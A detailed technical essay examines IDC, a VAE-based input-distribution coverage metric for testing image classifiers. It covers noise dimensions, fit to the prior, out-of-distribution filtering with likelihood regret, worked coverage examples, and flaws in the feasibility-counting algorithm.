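$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big]=I(x;z)+\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)+\sum_j\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of latent points over the whole dataset. The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much information a latent point contains about the image it came from. The middle term is the total correlation, which is 0 exactly when the latent dimensions are independent. The sum on the right measures how far the marginal distribution of each dimension is from the prior.

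An early variant, β-VAE, multiplies the whole penalty by a number β greater than 1, which also penalises the information that the decoder needs. The three kinds of VAE in the IDC experiments are more selective:

- β-TCVAE adds weight to the total correlation only.
- FactorVAE also penalises the total correlation, but estimates it with an extra network, which learns to tell real latent vectors from ones whose coordinates the program has shuffled between images.
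- Two-Stage VAE trains a second VAE on latent points sampled from the first, so that the final latent distribution comes closer to a standard normal.

The calculation of feasible combinations assumes that the latent dimensions are independent. If two dimensions always have the same value and a tester cuts each into 20 intervals, only 20 of the 400 pairs of intervals can occur. The other 380 stay in the denominator, so no test set can cover more than 5% of the pairs. Weaker dependence also lowers the maximum coverage, but by less.

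Independent dimensions and a good fit to the prior are hard to get at once. According to *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025), penalties added to separate the dimensions often pull the latent distribution away from the prior and leave holes in it. But methods that match the prior directly don't encourage the underlying features to line up with the latent axes.

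### Finding the noise dimensions

For each latent dimension, Dola and colleagues compute the KL divergence between the encoder's output and the prior, average it over a set of images, and drop the dimension if the average is below 0.01. They chose this threshold by looking for gaps among the KL values of twelve VAEs, and advise testers to do the same for other data. In a VAE for dSprites, the noise dimension averaged 0.0014, and the other five dimensions averaged about a thousand times more.

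(The paper's introduction describes the test as comparing the distribution of a dimension's values across the training set with a standard normal. Anyone who did this with the latent means would get things backwards. The means in a noise dimension all sit near 0, which is nothing like a standard normal, so the noise dimension would look informative. The tester has to compute the divergence for each image, from both the mean and the standard deviation, and then take the average.)

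A dimension can pass the test and still be almost useless for coverage. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) shows that in each dimension of an ideally trained VAE, the variance of the latent means and the average $\sigma^2$ add up to 1. If $\sigma$ is the same for every image, an average KL divergence of 0.01 then corresponds to latent means with a standard deviation of only 0.14. With 20 intervals of equal probability, over 99% of images would land in the middle six.

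Something similar happened in the Two-Stage VAE for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothes, shoes and bags. The threshold removed one dimension in which the test images reached only the two middle intervals. Another dimension passed although nine of its 20 intervals were unreachable. Dola and colleagues concede that 100% coverage is then impossible. The VAE keeps 15 dimensions, so a fifth of all triples include this one, and nine twentieths of the interval combinations in those triples can't occur. The highest possible 3-way score is therefore about 91%.

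The next table gives the number of dimensions that remain in each VAE and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with and without the noise dimensions. MMD measures the distance between the latent vectors and the prior.

| Data | VAE | Dimensions trained | Dimensions kept | MMD, all | MMD, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 6 | 6 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 8 | 7 | 0.143 | 0.093 |
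| MNIST | FactorVAE | 8 | 8 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| MNIST | Two-Stage | 10 | 9 | 0.078 | 0.039 |
| Fashion-MNIST | β-TCVAE | 6 | 4 | 0.237 | 0.073 |
| Fashion-MNIST | β-TCVAE | 16 | 4 | 0.472 | 0.067 |
| Fashion-MNIST | FactorVAE | 8 | 8 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two-Stage | 16 | 15 | 0.058 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10 | β-TCVAE | 32 | 11 | 0.353 | 0.126 |
| CIFAR-10 | β-TCVAE | 64 | 11 | 0.452 | 0.136 |
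| CIFAR-10 | FactorVAE | 32 | 25 | 0.120 | 0.087 |
| CIFAR-10 | Two-Stage | 64 | 63 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

Doubling the latent size of the β-TCVAE for CIFAR-10 from 32 to 64 dimensions leaves the number of active dimensions at 11, while the Two-Stage VAE keeps 63 active on the same images. The count depends on the training objective at least as much as on the data, so it doesn't show how many features the images have. *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* (2025) treats inactive dimensions as a benefit, because the remaining ones may be the physically meaningful variables. That may be true for physical simulations, but a heavy penalty can also switch off a dimension that carried a real feature, and the KL test can't distinguish that dimension from one that was never needed. Checking the reconstructed images is a better way to tell. If a shirt is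 reconstructed without its sleeves, for example, the VAE has dropped a feature.

### Checking the fit to the prior

MMD compares two sets of points through a kernel $k$, a function that is large for points close together and small for points far apart:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(u,u')]+\mathbb{E}[k(v,v')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(u,v)]$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are latent vectors of real images, and $v$ and $v'$ are random draws from a standard normal. If the two distributions are the same, points are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is 0. Removing the noise dimensions lowers the MMD of the larger β-TCVAE for CIFAR-10 from 0.45 to 0.14. This suggests that Dola and colleagues computed the MMD from the latent means, since points sampled from the encoder's distributions would match the prior almost perfectly in a noise dimension.

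Using the means is right here because IDC counts means. But even with perfect training, the means don't match the prior exactly. By Kalinin's result, a dimension with an average $\sigma^2$ of 0.5 has latent means with a variance of 0.5. If they are normally distributed, about 1% of images fall in the highest of 20 intervals, where the prior predicts 5%. Tests therefore reach the outermost intervals only a fifth as often as the calculation assumes.

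A distribution with variance 1 isn't necessarily normal. The KL penalty applies to each image separately, as *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) points out, so the latent distribution as a whole can have several peaks with gaps between them. To measure how much a VAE's behaviour changes away from the data, *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space* (2026) sorts latent points into ten groups by their position among the encoder's means, and again by what the decoder turns them into. In five VAEs trained on MNIST, the two sortings agreed on 77% of points sampled around real images and on 52.5% of points drawn from the prior. A good part of the region with high prior probability therefore isn't much like the region where real images fall, but it still counts toward IDC's denominator.

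A single MMD value can't show where such gaps are. *From Points to Spheres* (Shi, 2025) proposes a statistic that could help, the share of random draws from the prior that land close to the encoding of a real image. Shi uses it to monitor VAEs during training and doesn't apply it to testing, but a tester could compute it for each candidate and list the draws with no real image nearby.

### How the choice of VAE changes the score

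Dola and colleagues used the twelve models in the table to study how the VAE affects coverage. For each dataset, they built ten nested test sets by drawing 1,000 random test images and adding 1,000 more at a time, up to 10,000. They computed 3-way coverage with 20 intervals per dimension under each of the four VAEs and repeated the procedure 20 times. They summarized each VAE's results in each repetition as the area under the curve of coverage against test set size.

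On all three datasets, Two-Stage VAEs gave the highest scores, followed by FactorVAEs and then β-TCVAEs. All nine significance tests had p-values below 0.001. The order matches the MMD values, and Dola and colleagues conclude that a VAE with a lower MMD gives a "more sensitive" score. They recommend using MMD to choose a VAE.

Dola and colleagues trained each VAE once for this study. The 20 repetitions behind these p-values therefore show that the ranking doesn't depend on which tests the program drew, but not that it would hold after retraining the VAEs. The Two-Stage VAEs also had a different architecture and more dimensions than the others, so the study can't attribute their higher scores to the second stage.

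The bigger problem is that a higher score for the same tests doesn't make a VAE the better judge of them. Each triple of dimensions has $20^3=8{,}000$ combinations and each test covers one. If the latent vectors followed the prior exactly, then 10,000 random tests would on average cover

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{8000}\right)^{10000}\approx 71\%$$

of the combinations, however many dimensions there are. Any departure from the prior lowers this figure. (The full MNIST test set scores 59% under the smaller β-TCVAE.) So on random tests, ranking VAEs by score is nearly the same as ranking them by their fit to the prior.

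An encoder that ignored the image and output independent random numbers from a standard normal would have an MMD close to 0 and a score of about 71%, which is about as well as any encoder can do on both measures. It would still be useless, because its score wouldn't depend on the images. Showing that a VAE measures coverage well requires deliberately changing the variety of the tests and checking whether the score rises and falls with it. Dola and colleagues did this with dSprites, whose features are known, but only with β-TCVAE and FactorVAE, so the experiment provides no evidence for the kind of VAE they rank highest.

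Checking the decoder would catch the random encoder, since no decoder could reconstruct the right images from its output. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023), a doctoral thesis, uses such a check to choose VAEs for CIT4DNN, a test generator that works in the same kind of latent space. The thesis compares images from three VAEs with real test images on each of five datasets, using two measures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the two sets of images through the features of a pretrained network. The other measure, confusingly named "Coverage", is roughly the share of real images that have a generated image close by.

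A Two-Stage VAE with a better balance between reconstruction and penalty scored best on four of the five datasets by each measure. On pictures of aircraft runways, it reached a Coverage of 0.897, while a basic VAE reached 0.003. On simulated driving images, the best VAE reached only 0.274, which is a good reason to distrust any test coverage score that depends on that VAE. Generated images are indirect evidence about the encoder, but they are better evidence than MMD of what the VAE has learned.

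Some newer models replace the standard normal prior. *eXact-Prior Variational Autoencoder (X-VAE)* (2026) fits a mixture of normal distributions to the data and uses that as the prior. On synthetic data with three clusters, this kept the clusters apart, while a standard normal prior merged them. IDC can't use such a prior without changes, because its calculation of feasible combinations needs a prior that is the same in every direction. Generative adversarial networks, another common kind of image generator, usually have no encoder, so they can produce new tests but can't score existing ones.

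### Ways the VAE goes wrong

Dola and colleagues accept that the VAE may spread one feature over several dimensions or put several features into one. They argue that some interval will contain the feature anyway, because the intervals span the whole latent space. That's true, but spreading or merging features changes what a coverage percentage means. Kalinin trained VAEs with two latent dimensions on rotated digits, and the latent space encoded the rotation angle as a ring, with a radius of $\sqrt2$ in the idealised version. Dividing each dimension into four equally probable intervals, with boundaries at −0.67, 0 and 0.67, gives 16 cells. The ring passes through all but the central four, so rotating a single image covers 75% of the cells.

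Independent latent dimensions would rule out a ring, but they could still mix features. If two features are independent and standard normal, rotating the axes by 45° gives two new dimensions that are also independent and standard normal, but each blends both features. The total correlation and the MMD are 0 before and after the rotation, so neither detects the mixing. A tester can detect it by changing one feature of an image, such as its brightness, and counting how many latent dimensions change.

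The VAE may never represent rare features at all. In Kalinin's model, which replaces each class with a single typical image, this depends on a "coupling" that grows with the difference between the images and shrinks as the penalty gets heavier. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, keeping it separate is the better solution once the coupling exceeds about 7.5. But a VAE that starts training with the classes merged can keep them merged until the coupling reaches about 50. Between those two values, the outcome may depend on the random starting point, which is a reason to train more than once.

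Even when the VAE separates a rare class, that class may get very little of the prior's probability. In one of Kalinin's calculations, a class with 5% of the data received 0.2%. With 20 intervals of equal probability, each holds 5%, so the whole class could fit inside one interval, and tests could vary widely within the class without increasing coverage. This is a theoretical result for a simplified model, but a real VAE is easy to check by encoding and decoding a few sevens with a bar through them and seeing whether the bar is still there.

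If the training data lack part of the operating domain, neither the reconstructions nor the MMD will reveal the gap. If a driving network's training set contains no snow, the VAE trained on it has no latent combination that represents snow, and a test set without snow can reach 100% coverage. Evidence of the gap has to come from outside the training data, for example when the out-of-distribution filter rejects many of the images that the cameras collect in use.

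The VAE may also receive less detail than the network under test. For ImageNet, Dola and colleagues shrank the images from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32 to speed up training. Their FactorVAE kept 33 of its 64 dimensions, and they conclude from the experiment that IDC works on complex data. But the tested networks received the full-size images, and the VAE can't represent a texture that disappears at 32 by 32. A tester can measure the effect of this loss by shrinking each test image, enlarging it again, and comparing the network's predictions on the two versions. The latent vector barely changes, so if the network's prediction often changes, the network relies on detail that the coverage score doesn't reflect.

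## Deciding which test inputs may count

A VAE's encoder gives even a picture of static a latent vector, so static would cover combinations just as a real digit does. Conventional programs usually handle bad input in a separate block of code, so tests of bad input mostly raise the coverage of that block. A neural network has no such block, as Dola and colleagues point out in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. They also ran three test generators on classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers, and a VAE-based filter rejected an average of 42% of the generated tests.

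IDC therefore counts a test only if an out-of-distribution detector accepts the image and the image's latent vector lies in a shell that holds most of the prior's probability.

### Why a likelihood threshold fails

The obvious detector, which rejects images that a generative model rates below some likelihood threshold, fails badly in practice. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) trained a VAE on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. On average, the VAE gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's test images, and it gave the highest to images of a single colour.

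Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, trace this to simplicity. They took images of random noise and simplified them by averaging larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose as the images got simpler. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed file size was below −0.9. Their detector corrects for this by subtracting the compressed size $L(x)$ from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per pixel value:

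$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x)$$

The score is the number of bits per value that a generative model needs to encode an image, minus the number a compressor needs, and a high score marks an outlier. This correction works well for Glow and PixelCNN++, which model every pixel, but it can fail for a VAE, which has to represent the image with a few latent dimensions. Suppose a compressor needs 5 bits per value for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph and about 8 for random noise, which can't be compressed. In Xiao and colleagues' measurements, Glow needed 4.05 bits for the photographs and 9.38 for noise, so the scores are about −1 and 1.4, and noise scores higher, as it should. Their VAE needed 4.12 and 5.98, so the scores are about −0.9 and −2, which wrongly makes noise look more normal than a photograph.

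### Likelihood regret, step by step

Dola and colleagues use likelihood regret, Xiao and colleagues' alternative, which measures how much the VAE's likelihood for an image improves when the encoder trains on that image alone:

1. Estimate the log-likelihood of the image $x$ under the trained VAE.
2. Copy the encoder and train the copy on $x$ alone for a fixed number of steps (100 in the original experiments), leaving the decoder unchanged.
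3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the new encoder.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second.

$$\mathrm{LR}(x)=\mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\phi_x)-\mathcal{L}(x;\theta^*,\phi^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\phi^*$ are the decoder and encoder weights from ordinary training, $\phi_x$ is the encoder after the extra steps, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the estimated log-likelihood. The extra steps usually raise the likelihood of an unfamiliar image more than that of a familiar one, which the encoder already handles nearly as well as it can. The decoder has to stay fixed because a VAE that can change all its weights will fit any single image, familiar or not.

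The table compares detectors for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The numbers are the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that a random outlier gets a more suspicious score than a random CIFAR-10 image. A perfect detector scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means the detector nearly always rates outliers as less suspicious than CIFAR-10 images. "Latent distance" combines the Mahalanobis distance from the average latent vector with the reconstruction error.

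| Outliers | Likelihood | Likelihood regret | Input complexity (PNG) | Latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.008 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.279 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.576 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.527 |
| One plain colour | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1 | 0.431 |
| Random noise | 1 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 0.983 |

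Likelihood regret is the only method here that never fails outright, which is a good reason to choose it for a VAE. Xiao and colleagues found that it works about equally well with KL penalty weights from 0.1 to 10. But it is weak on faces and scenes, whose textures resemble those of CIFAR-10 photographs. When the extra training also changed the decoder, the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.875 to 0.195.

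### Setting the threshold

The filter needs a threshold above which an input's regret is too high to accept. Dola and colleagues set it using datasets that they choose to treat as out-of-distribution. For dSprites, these are MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), images of constant value and Gaussian noise. They compute the regret of these outliers and of real dSprites images, then calculate the F-score at a range of thresholds. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted images that are real dSprites images, and recall, the share of real dSprites images that the filter accepts. The best F-score for dSprites comes at a threshold of 40.3. In a worked example with four test images, this threshold rejects an all-black image and accepts the other three.

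Which threshold has the best F-score depends on how many outliers the tester collects. Suppose there are 1,000 real images. A loose threshold accepts 980 of them and 10% of the outliers, and a strict one accepts 900 and 2%. With 1,000 outliers, the loose threshold scores slightly higher, at 0.942 against 0.938. With 7,000 outliers, the number that Dola and colleagues sampled for MNIST, the strict threshold scores much higher, at 0.88 against 0.73. Choosing it excludes a tenth of the real images from the coverage count because of a ratio of outliers to real images that needn't resemble the one in the test set.

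The kind of outlier also matters, and none of the dSprites outliers looks much like a dSprites image. If their regret is far above that of the real images, every threshold in between has nearly the same F-score, so calibration can't determine which is best. dSprites contains no triangles, and the regret of a white triangle on a black background could fall between the two.

Serrà and colleagues describe another option, which is to set the threshold at a quantile of the scores of in-distribution images. If 1% of these images score above the threshold, the filter wrongly rejects about 1% of in-distribution inputs. This method needs no outliers, but it doesn't estimate how many outliers get through. They suggest using the training images, but images held back from training are safer. With their score and a Glow model, CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 0.618 against the training images,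 instead of the ideal 0.5. Xiao and colleagues likewise note that a VAE that overfits its training data gives larger regret to ordinary test images.

### The target-density shell

If an image passes the detector, IDC next checks how far its latent vector is from the origin. Under a standard normal prior in $k$ dimensions, this distance follows a chi distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. The tester chooses a target density $d$, and IDC keeps the latent vectors $z$ with

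$$r_{\mathrm{in}}\le\|z\|\le r_{\mathrm{out}},\qquad \Pr(r_{\mathrm{in}}\le\|z\|\le r_{\mathrm{out}})=d$$

For the five useful dimensions of dSprites and $d=0.9999$, the radii are 0.25 and 5.22.

(Dola and colleagues define the shell as the thinnest one with probability $d$, but these radii cut off equal probability, about 0.00005, at each end. The thinnest shell would run from about 0.20 to 5.11. The difference hardly matters.)

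The centre is excluded, even though the prior's density is highest there, because a small ball around the origin has so little volume that almost no points fall in it. With 63 dimensions and the same target density, the inner and outer radii are about 5.3 and 10.8, so the excluded central region is large. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) make a similar point about whole images in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They attribute the failure of likelihood thresholds to the difference between where a model's density is highest and its typical set, the region where its samples usually fall.

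Dola and colleagues intend the target density to reflect how thorough the testing should be, and they suggest 0.95 for a non-critical system and 0.99999 for a critical one. In five dimensions, a density of 0.95 gives a shell with inner and outer radii of about 0.91 and 3.58. The same shell determines which combinations are feasible and so belong in the denominator of the coverage score. A lower density therefore reduces what the tests must cover, but it also discards more ordinary tests, about one in twenty at 0.95 if the latent vectors follow the prior.

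Kalinin's result implies, though, that the latent means vary less than the prior predicts, and the effect on the shell test grows with the number of dimensions. If the means in all 63 dimensions had a variance of 0.5, about 30% of ordinary images would fall inside the inner radius and not count. Noise dimensions would have a similar effect, so IDC leaves them out of the distance. The Two-Stage VAE with 63 dimensions fits the prior closely and probably avoids the problem. A tester can check by counting how many held-out real images the shell rejects. A shell set at 0.9999 should reject about one in 10,000.

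The shell can't replace the detector, because nothing in the VAE's training pushes invalid images outside it. The latent-distance column in the table above is only indirect evidence of this, since that score also includes reconstruction error, but its AUROC on house numbers is 0.279, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

### What filtering costs, and whether detectors agree

Filtering test inputs by likelihood regret took over 99% of the runtime on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On 10,000 MNIST tests with a small VAE, the filter took 8,216 seconds, while encoding the images, calculating the feasible combinations and counting coverage took about 5 seconds in total. For CIFAR-10 the filter took 10,968 seconds, and the other three steps took only 60 seconds even with the 63-dimensional VAE.

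Dola and colleagues compared three detectors on 2,000 CIFAR-10 tests that they had generated with two tools, DeepTest and DeepXplore:

| Detector | Tests accepted | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood regret | 1,686 | 1.17 |
| Input complexity | 1,845 | 0.19 |
| ODIN | 1,628 | 0.09 |

Using ODIN, a detector based on a classifier's output probabilities, cut IDC's total runtime on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images from about three hours to 15 minutes. With likelihood regret, a tester can save the decisions and reuse them until the images or the VAE change, so a slow filter may be tolerable for a fixed test set. It is a much greater burden when a generator produces thousands of new tests a day.

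These counts show how strict each detector is but not how accurate. Nobody labelled the 2,000 tests as in- or out-of-distribution, so it is unknown whether the 159 extra tests that input complexity accepted were in-distribution. Likelihood regret and ODIN accepted similar numbers of tests, but the two sets could have as few as 1,314 in common.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* shows that detectors can disagree on generated tests. It describes two filters for MNIST, one using a VAE and one using PixelCNN++, with thresholds set against Fashion-MNIST. Both had an F-score of 0.99, and each misjudged less than 2% of either dataset. Dola and colleagues then applied them to tests from DLFuzz, which alters images slightly to make a network fail. The PixelCNN++ filter rejected all of them. The VAE filter rejected between 36% and 46% of the tests for three classifiers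 and under 1% for a fourth. Separating digits from clothing is easy, so a filter's accuracy at that task is a very poor guide to how it will treat slightly altered digits.

Most of the experiments on IDC provide no evidence about the filter. Dola and colleagues assumed that each dataset's own test images were in-distribution and used the detector only when measuring runtime or scoring generated tests.

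### Newer evidence on detectors

The three detectors in the comparison date from 2020 or earlier, and later work criticizes them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty, or on distance in its feature space, measure something other than whether an input is out-of-distribution. They describe the resulting errors as irreducible, and argue that larger models, more data, combining the two approaches and training on example outliers don't fix the mismatch.

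ODIN belongs to the uncertainty group, and the criticism is especially serious for a coverage score. A blurred image of a cat that could pass for a dog is in-distribution, and it is a useful test because the classifier may get it wrong. ODIN may reject it because the classifier is unsure, and accept a meaningless image that the classifier labels confidently. If the classifier is the network under test, its weaknesses affect which tests count, and the score is no longer black-box.

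Li and colleagues conclude that generative detectors have fundamental limitations of their own. The bias toward simple images persists in newer generative models such as diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) finds that an image's complexity strongly affects the likelihoods of these models too. It proposes a complexity-corrected likelihood ratio, with results comparable to the best generative detectors. However, these results are for telling one dataset from another, while a coverage filter often has to judge altered copies of images from a single dataset.

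### What each error does to the score

An outlier is most likely to pass the filter when it resembles the training data. CIFAR-100, for example, contains photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but from different classes. Using input complexity, Serrà and colleagues measured an AUROC for CIFAR-100 images of 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with PixelCNN++, the latter barely better than guessing. A photograph of a whale could therefore pass the filter for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no correct label for it. If its latent vector falls into a combination that no other test has reached, the coverage score rises even though the tests are no more thorough.

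If the filter rejects a rare but valid input, the coverage score comes out too low. When Dola and colleagues brightened images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the filter rejected the vast majority, although many of the brightened digits were presumably still legible. Losing an ordinary image matters little, because other tests probably cover the same combinations of features. But a rare image may be the only test that reaches its combination, and that combination still counts in the denominator of the score. If the tester adds another suitable image to fill the gap, the filter rejects that one too. Rejected tests shouldn't count toward coverage, but because some may be valid, the tester should keep them, run them on the network and look at the failures.

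**An in-distribution image may have no valid label.** Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector accepts a letter O or a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9. Both count toward coverage, which makes the score too high because some covered combinations contain no test that could reveal a misprediction. Only a person or a labelling rule can find such images.

Rejecting rare inputs from the tests does less harm if the deployed system rejects them too. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* sketches a system that runs an out-of-distribution detector before the deployed network and returns an error instead of a prediction when the detector rejects an input. If the same detector, with the same threshold, also filters the tests, the network never receives the inputs that the coverage score ignores. A handwritten seven with a bar through it, for example, would go to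 a postal worker instead. The detector then needs its own test set, with plenty of inputs from outside the distribution.

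## Dividing the latent space and computing the score

IDC scores a test set by turning each accepted image into a short list of interval numbers and counting the combinations that appear. Dola and colleagues start from the images that passed the out-of-distribution filter and proceed as follows:

1. Run each image through the VAE's encoder and keep only the means, one per latent dimension.
2. Drop the noise dimensions. If the remaining means lie outside the target-density shell, discard the image.
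3. Cut each remaining dimension into $m$ intervals that hold equal probability under the standard normal prior, and note which interval each mean falls into.
4. For every choice of $t$ dimensions, record the image's $t$ intervals. Each record is one $t$-way combination.
5. Pool the combinations from all the images, count each one once, and divide by the number of feasible combinations.

$$\mathrm{IDC}_t(T)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x\in T^*}C_t(x)\right|}{\binom{k}{t}\,F_t}$$

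Here $T^*$ is the set of tests that the filter and the shell accept, $C_t(x)$ is the set of $t$-way combinations that test $x$ covers, and $k$ is the number of dimensions left. $F_t$ is the number of feasible interval combinations for one choice of $t$ dimensions and is at most $m^t$.

The boundaries in step 3 are quantiles of the standard normal distribution. With $m=4$ they are −0.67, 0 and 0.67. With $m=20$, the intervals next to 0 are 0.126 wide, and the outermost two contain everything below −1.645 and everything above 1.645.

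Dola and colleagues say that any consistent choice of value from the encoder's distribution would work in principle, and that they use the mean because it is the most likely value. A random draw would be a bad choice because two identical copies of an image could land in different intervals, so a tester could raise the score by adding duplicates.

For a VAE with 6 useful dimensions, 20 intervals and $t=3$, there are 20 ways to choose three dimensions and $20^3=8{,}000$ interval combinations for each, which makes 160,000 combinations. Each test covers 20 of them, so 100% coverage requires at least 8,000 tests.

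*TEASMA* describes the number of latent dimensions in IDC as a parameter. Changing it changes the total number of combinations but not the share that one test can cover. The CIFAR-10 VAEs with 11 and 63 useful dimensions give 1.3 million and 318 million 3-way combinations. A single test covers 165 of the first and 39,711 of the second, which is one in 8,000 in both cases.

### The dSprites example

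In Dola and colleagues' dSprites example, the out-of-distribution filter rejects one of the four test images, and the other three lie inside the shell. Five of the VAE's ten latent dimensions are noise.

With $t=1$, each combination is one interval of one dimension, so five useful dimensions with four intervals each give 20 combinations to cover. Three images with five means each could cover at most 15. They cover 11, so the score is 11/20, or 55%.

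Dola and colleagues add that two more well-chosen images would cover the nine missing intervals. Each of the five dimensions can therefore be missing at most two of its four intervals, so four dimensions must be missing two each and the fifth must be missing one. This means that two of the three images fell into the same interval in four of the five dimensions.

One-way coverage ignores how features combine. Four images could reach 100% here if each took a different interval in every dimension. For example, the smallest shape could be at the far left and the largest at the far right, leaving small shapes on the right untested.

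### A two-way example by hand

Take an invented VAE with four latent dimensions, the last of which is noise. There are four intervals per dimension, numbered 1 to 4 from the lowest values to the highest. The target density is 0.9999, which for three dimensions gives a shell with radii of about 0.06 and 4.75. Four images have passed the out-of-distribution filter:

| Test | Encoder's means | Distance from origin, noise dropped | Intervals |
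|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.20, 0.30, 0.90, 0.01 | 1.53 | 1, 3, 4 |
| B | −0.90, 0.50, −0.40, −0.02 | 1.10 | 1, 3, 2 |
| C | 0.20, −1.10, 0.75, 0.00 | 1.35 | 3, 1, 4 |
| D | 3.10, −2.80, 2.90, 0.01 | 5.09 | not counted |

Test D lies outside the shell, so only A, B and C count. Three dimensions form three pairs, and each pair has 16 interval combinations, so the denominator is 48.

| Pair of dimensions | Test A | Test B | Test C | Different combinations |
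|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 3–1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 1–4 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 3–4 | 3–2 | 1–4 | 3 |

The tests cover 8 of the 48 combinations, or 17%. If test D had counted, its intervals (4, 1, 4) would have added two combinations and raised the score to 21%.

The same three test images score 50% with $t=1$ and 5% with $t=3$, so an IDC score means little without the values of $t$ and $m$.

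### Counting the feasible combinations

A $t$-way combination is feasible if some latent vector inside the shell has values in those $t$ intervals, with any values in the other $k-t$ dimensions. Computing the denominator therefore requires checking every interval combination, and there are $m^t$ of them for each choice of $t$ dimensions. Dola and colleagues reduce this work in several ways.

The prior is the same in every direction and every dimension has the same intervals, so each choice of $t$ dimensions has the same number of feasible combinations. The algorithm counts them for one choice and multiplies by $\binom{k}{t}$.

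The algorithm searches depth-first, building combinations one interval at a time. If no latent vector in the shell fits the intervals chosen so far, it skips every longer combination that begins with them.

Whether a combination of intervals is feasible doesn't depend on which dimension each interval is in. For example, interval 2 in one dimension and interval 4 in another is feasible exactly when the reverse is. The algorithm therefore stores the count for each unordered collection of intervals and reuses it. For $t=3$, this reduces the checks of complete triples from 1,000 to 220 with ten intervals, and from 8,000 to 1,540 with 20. With ten intervals, the printed algorithm also checks the 10 single intervals and 55 unordered pairs along the way.

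**Squared coordinates.** The distance from the origin involves squares and a square root, which make the condition slow for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The algorithm therefore uses the square of each coordinate as its variable. An interval from 0.67 to 1.15 becomes one from 0.45 to 1.32, and the shell condition becomes

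$$r_{\mathrm{in}}^2\le s_1+s_2+\dots+s_k\le r_{\mathrm{out}}^2$$

where $s_i$ is the squared coordinate in dimension $i$. This condition is linear, so the solver handles it quickly. The whole count took between 0.9 and 1.5 seconds in the runtime experiments.

A solver isn't really necessary for this problem. The coordinates vary continuously, so their sum of squares can take any value between its minimum and its maximum. A combination is feasible if the minimum is at most $r_{\mathrm{out}}^2$ and the maximum is at least $r_{\mathrm{in}}^2$. Checking both conditions takes a few additions.

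The printed algorithm adds a subtotal to the running count only in the branch for collections the search has already seen, so new collections are never counted. With $t=1$ every collection is new, and the algorithm returns 0. Dola's thesis contains the same error, which can be fixed by moving the addition out of that branch.

The other problem arises when $m$ is odd. The middle interval then runs from $-a$ to $a$, and both ends have the square $a^2$, so the check computes a range of zero width. With five intervals and $t=3$, the algorithm would reject every triple that includes a middle interval and count 64 feasible combinations instead of 125. The definition of IDC rules this out because it doesn't allow an interval to straddle 0. IDC therefore needs an even number of intervals, whereas Byun and Rayadurgam used three sections.

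### When feasibility matters

With 20 intervals and $t=3$, the shell excludes no triples. The triples farthest from the origin have all three values in outermost intervals, which start 1.645 from 0, so their nearest point to the origin is $1.645\times\sqrt3\approx2.85$ away. The outer radius for five dimensions at a density of 0.9999 is 5.22, and a tester would need more than 750 intervals per dimension before it excluded any triple. The inner radius can't exclude any either when $k$ is larger than $t$, because the remaining dimensions can always take values far enough from 0.

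The same holds for all the VAEs in the IDC experiments, the smallest of which has four useful dimensions. The denominator is always simply $\binom{k}{t}m^t$, so a tester could use that formula without running the algorithm and get the same scores.

Lowering the target density here can only lower the score and make 100% harder to reach, although Dola and colleagues intend it to relax the requirement. At a density of 0.95, the outer radius for five dimensions is still 3.58, so every triple stays in the denominator, while the narrower shell discards more tests. In five dimensions, the density would have to fall to about 0.7 before any triple became infeasible, and even then only eight of the 8,000 combinations for each choice of dimensions would drop out of the denominator.

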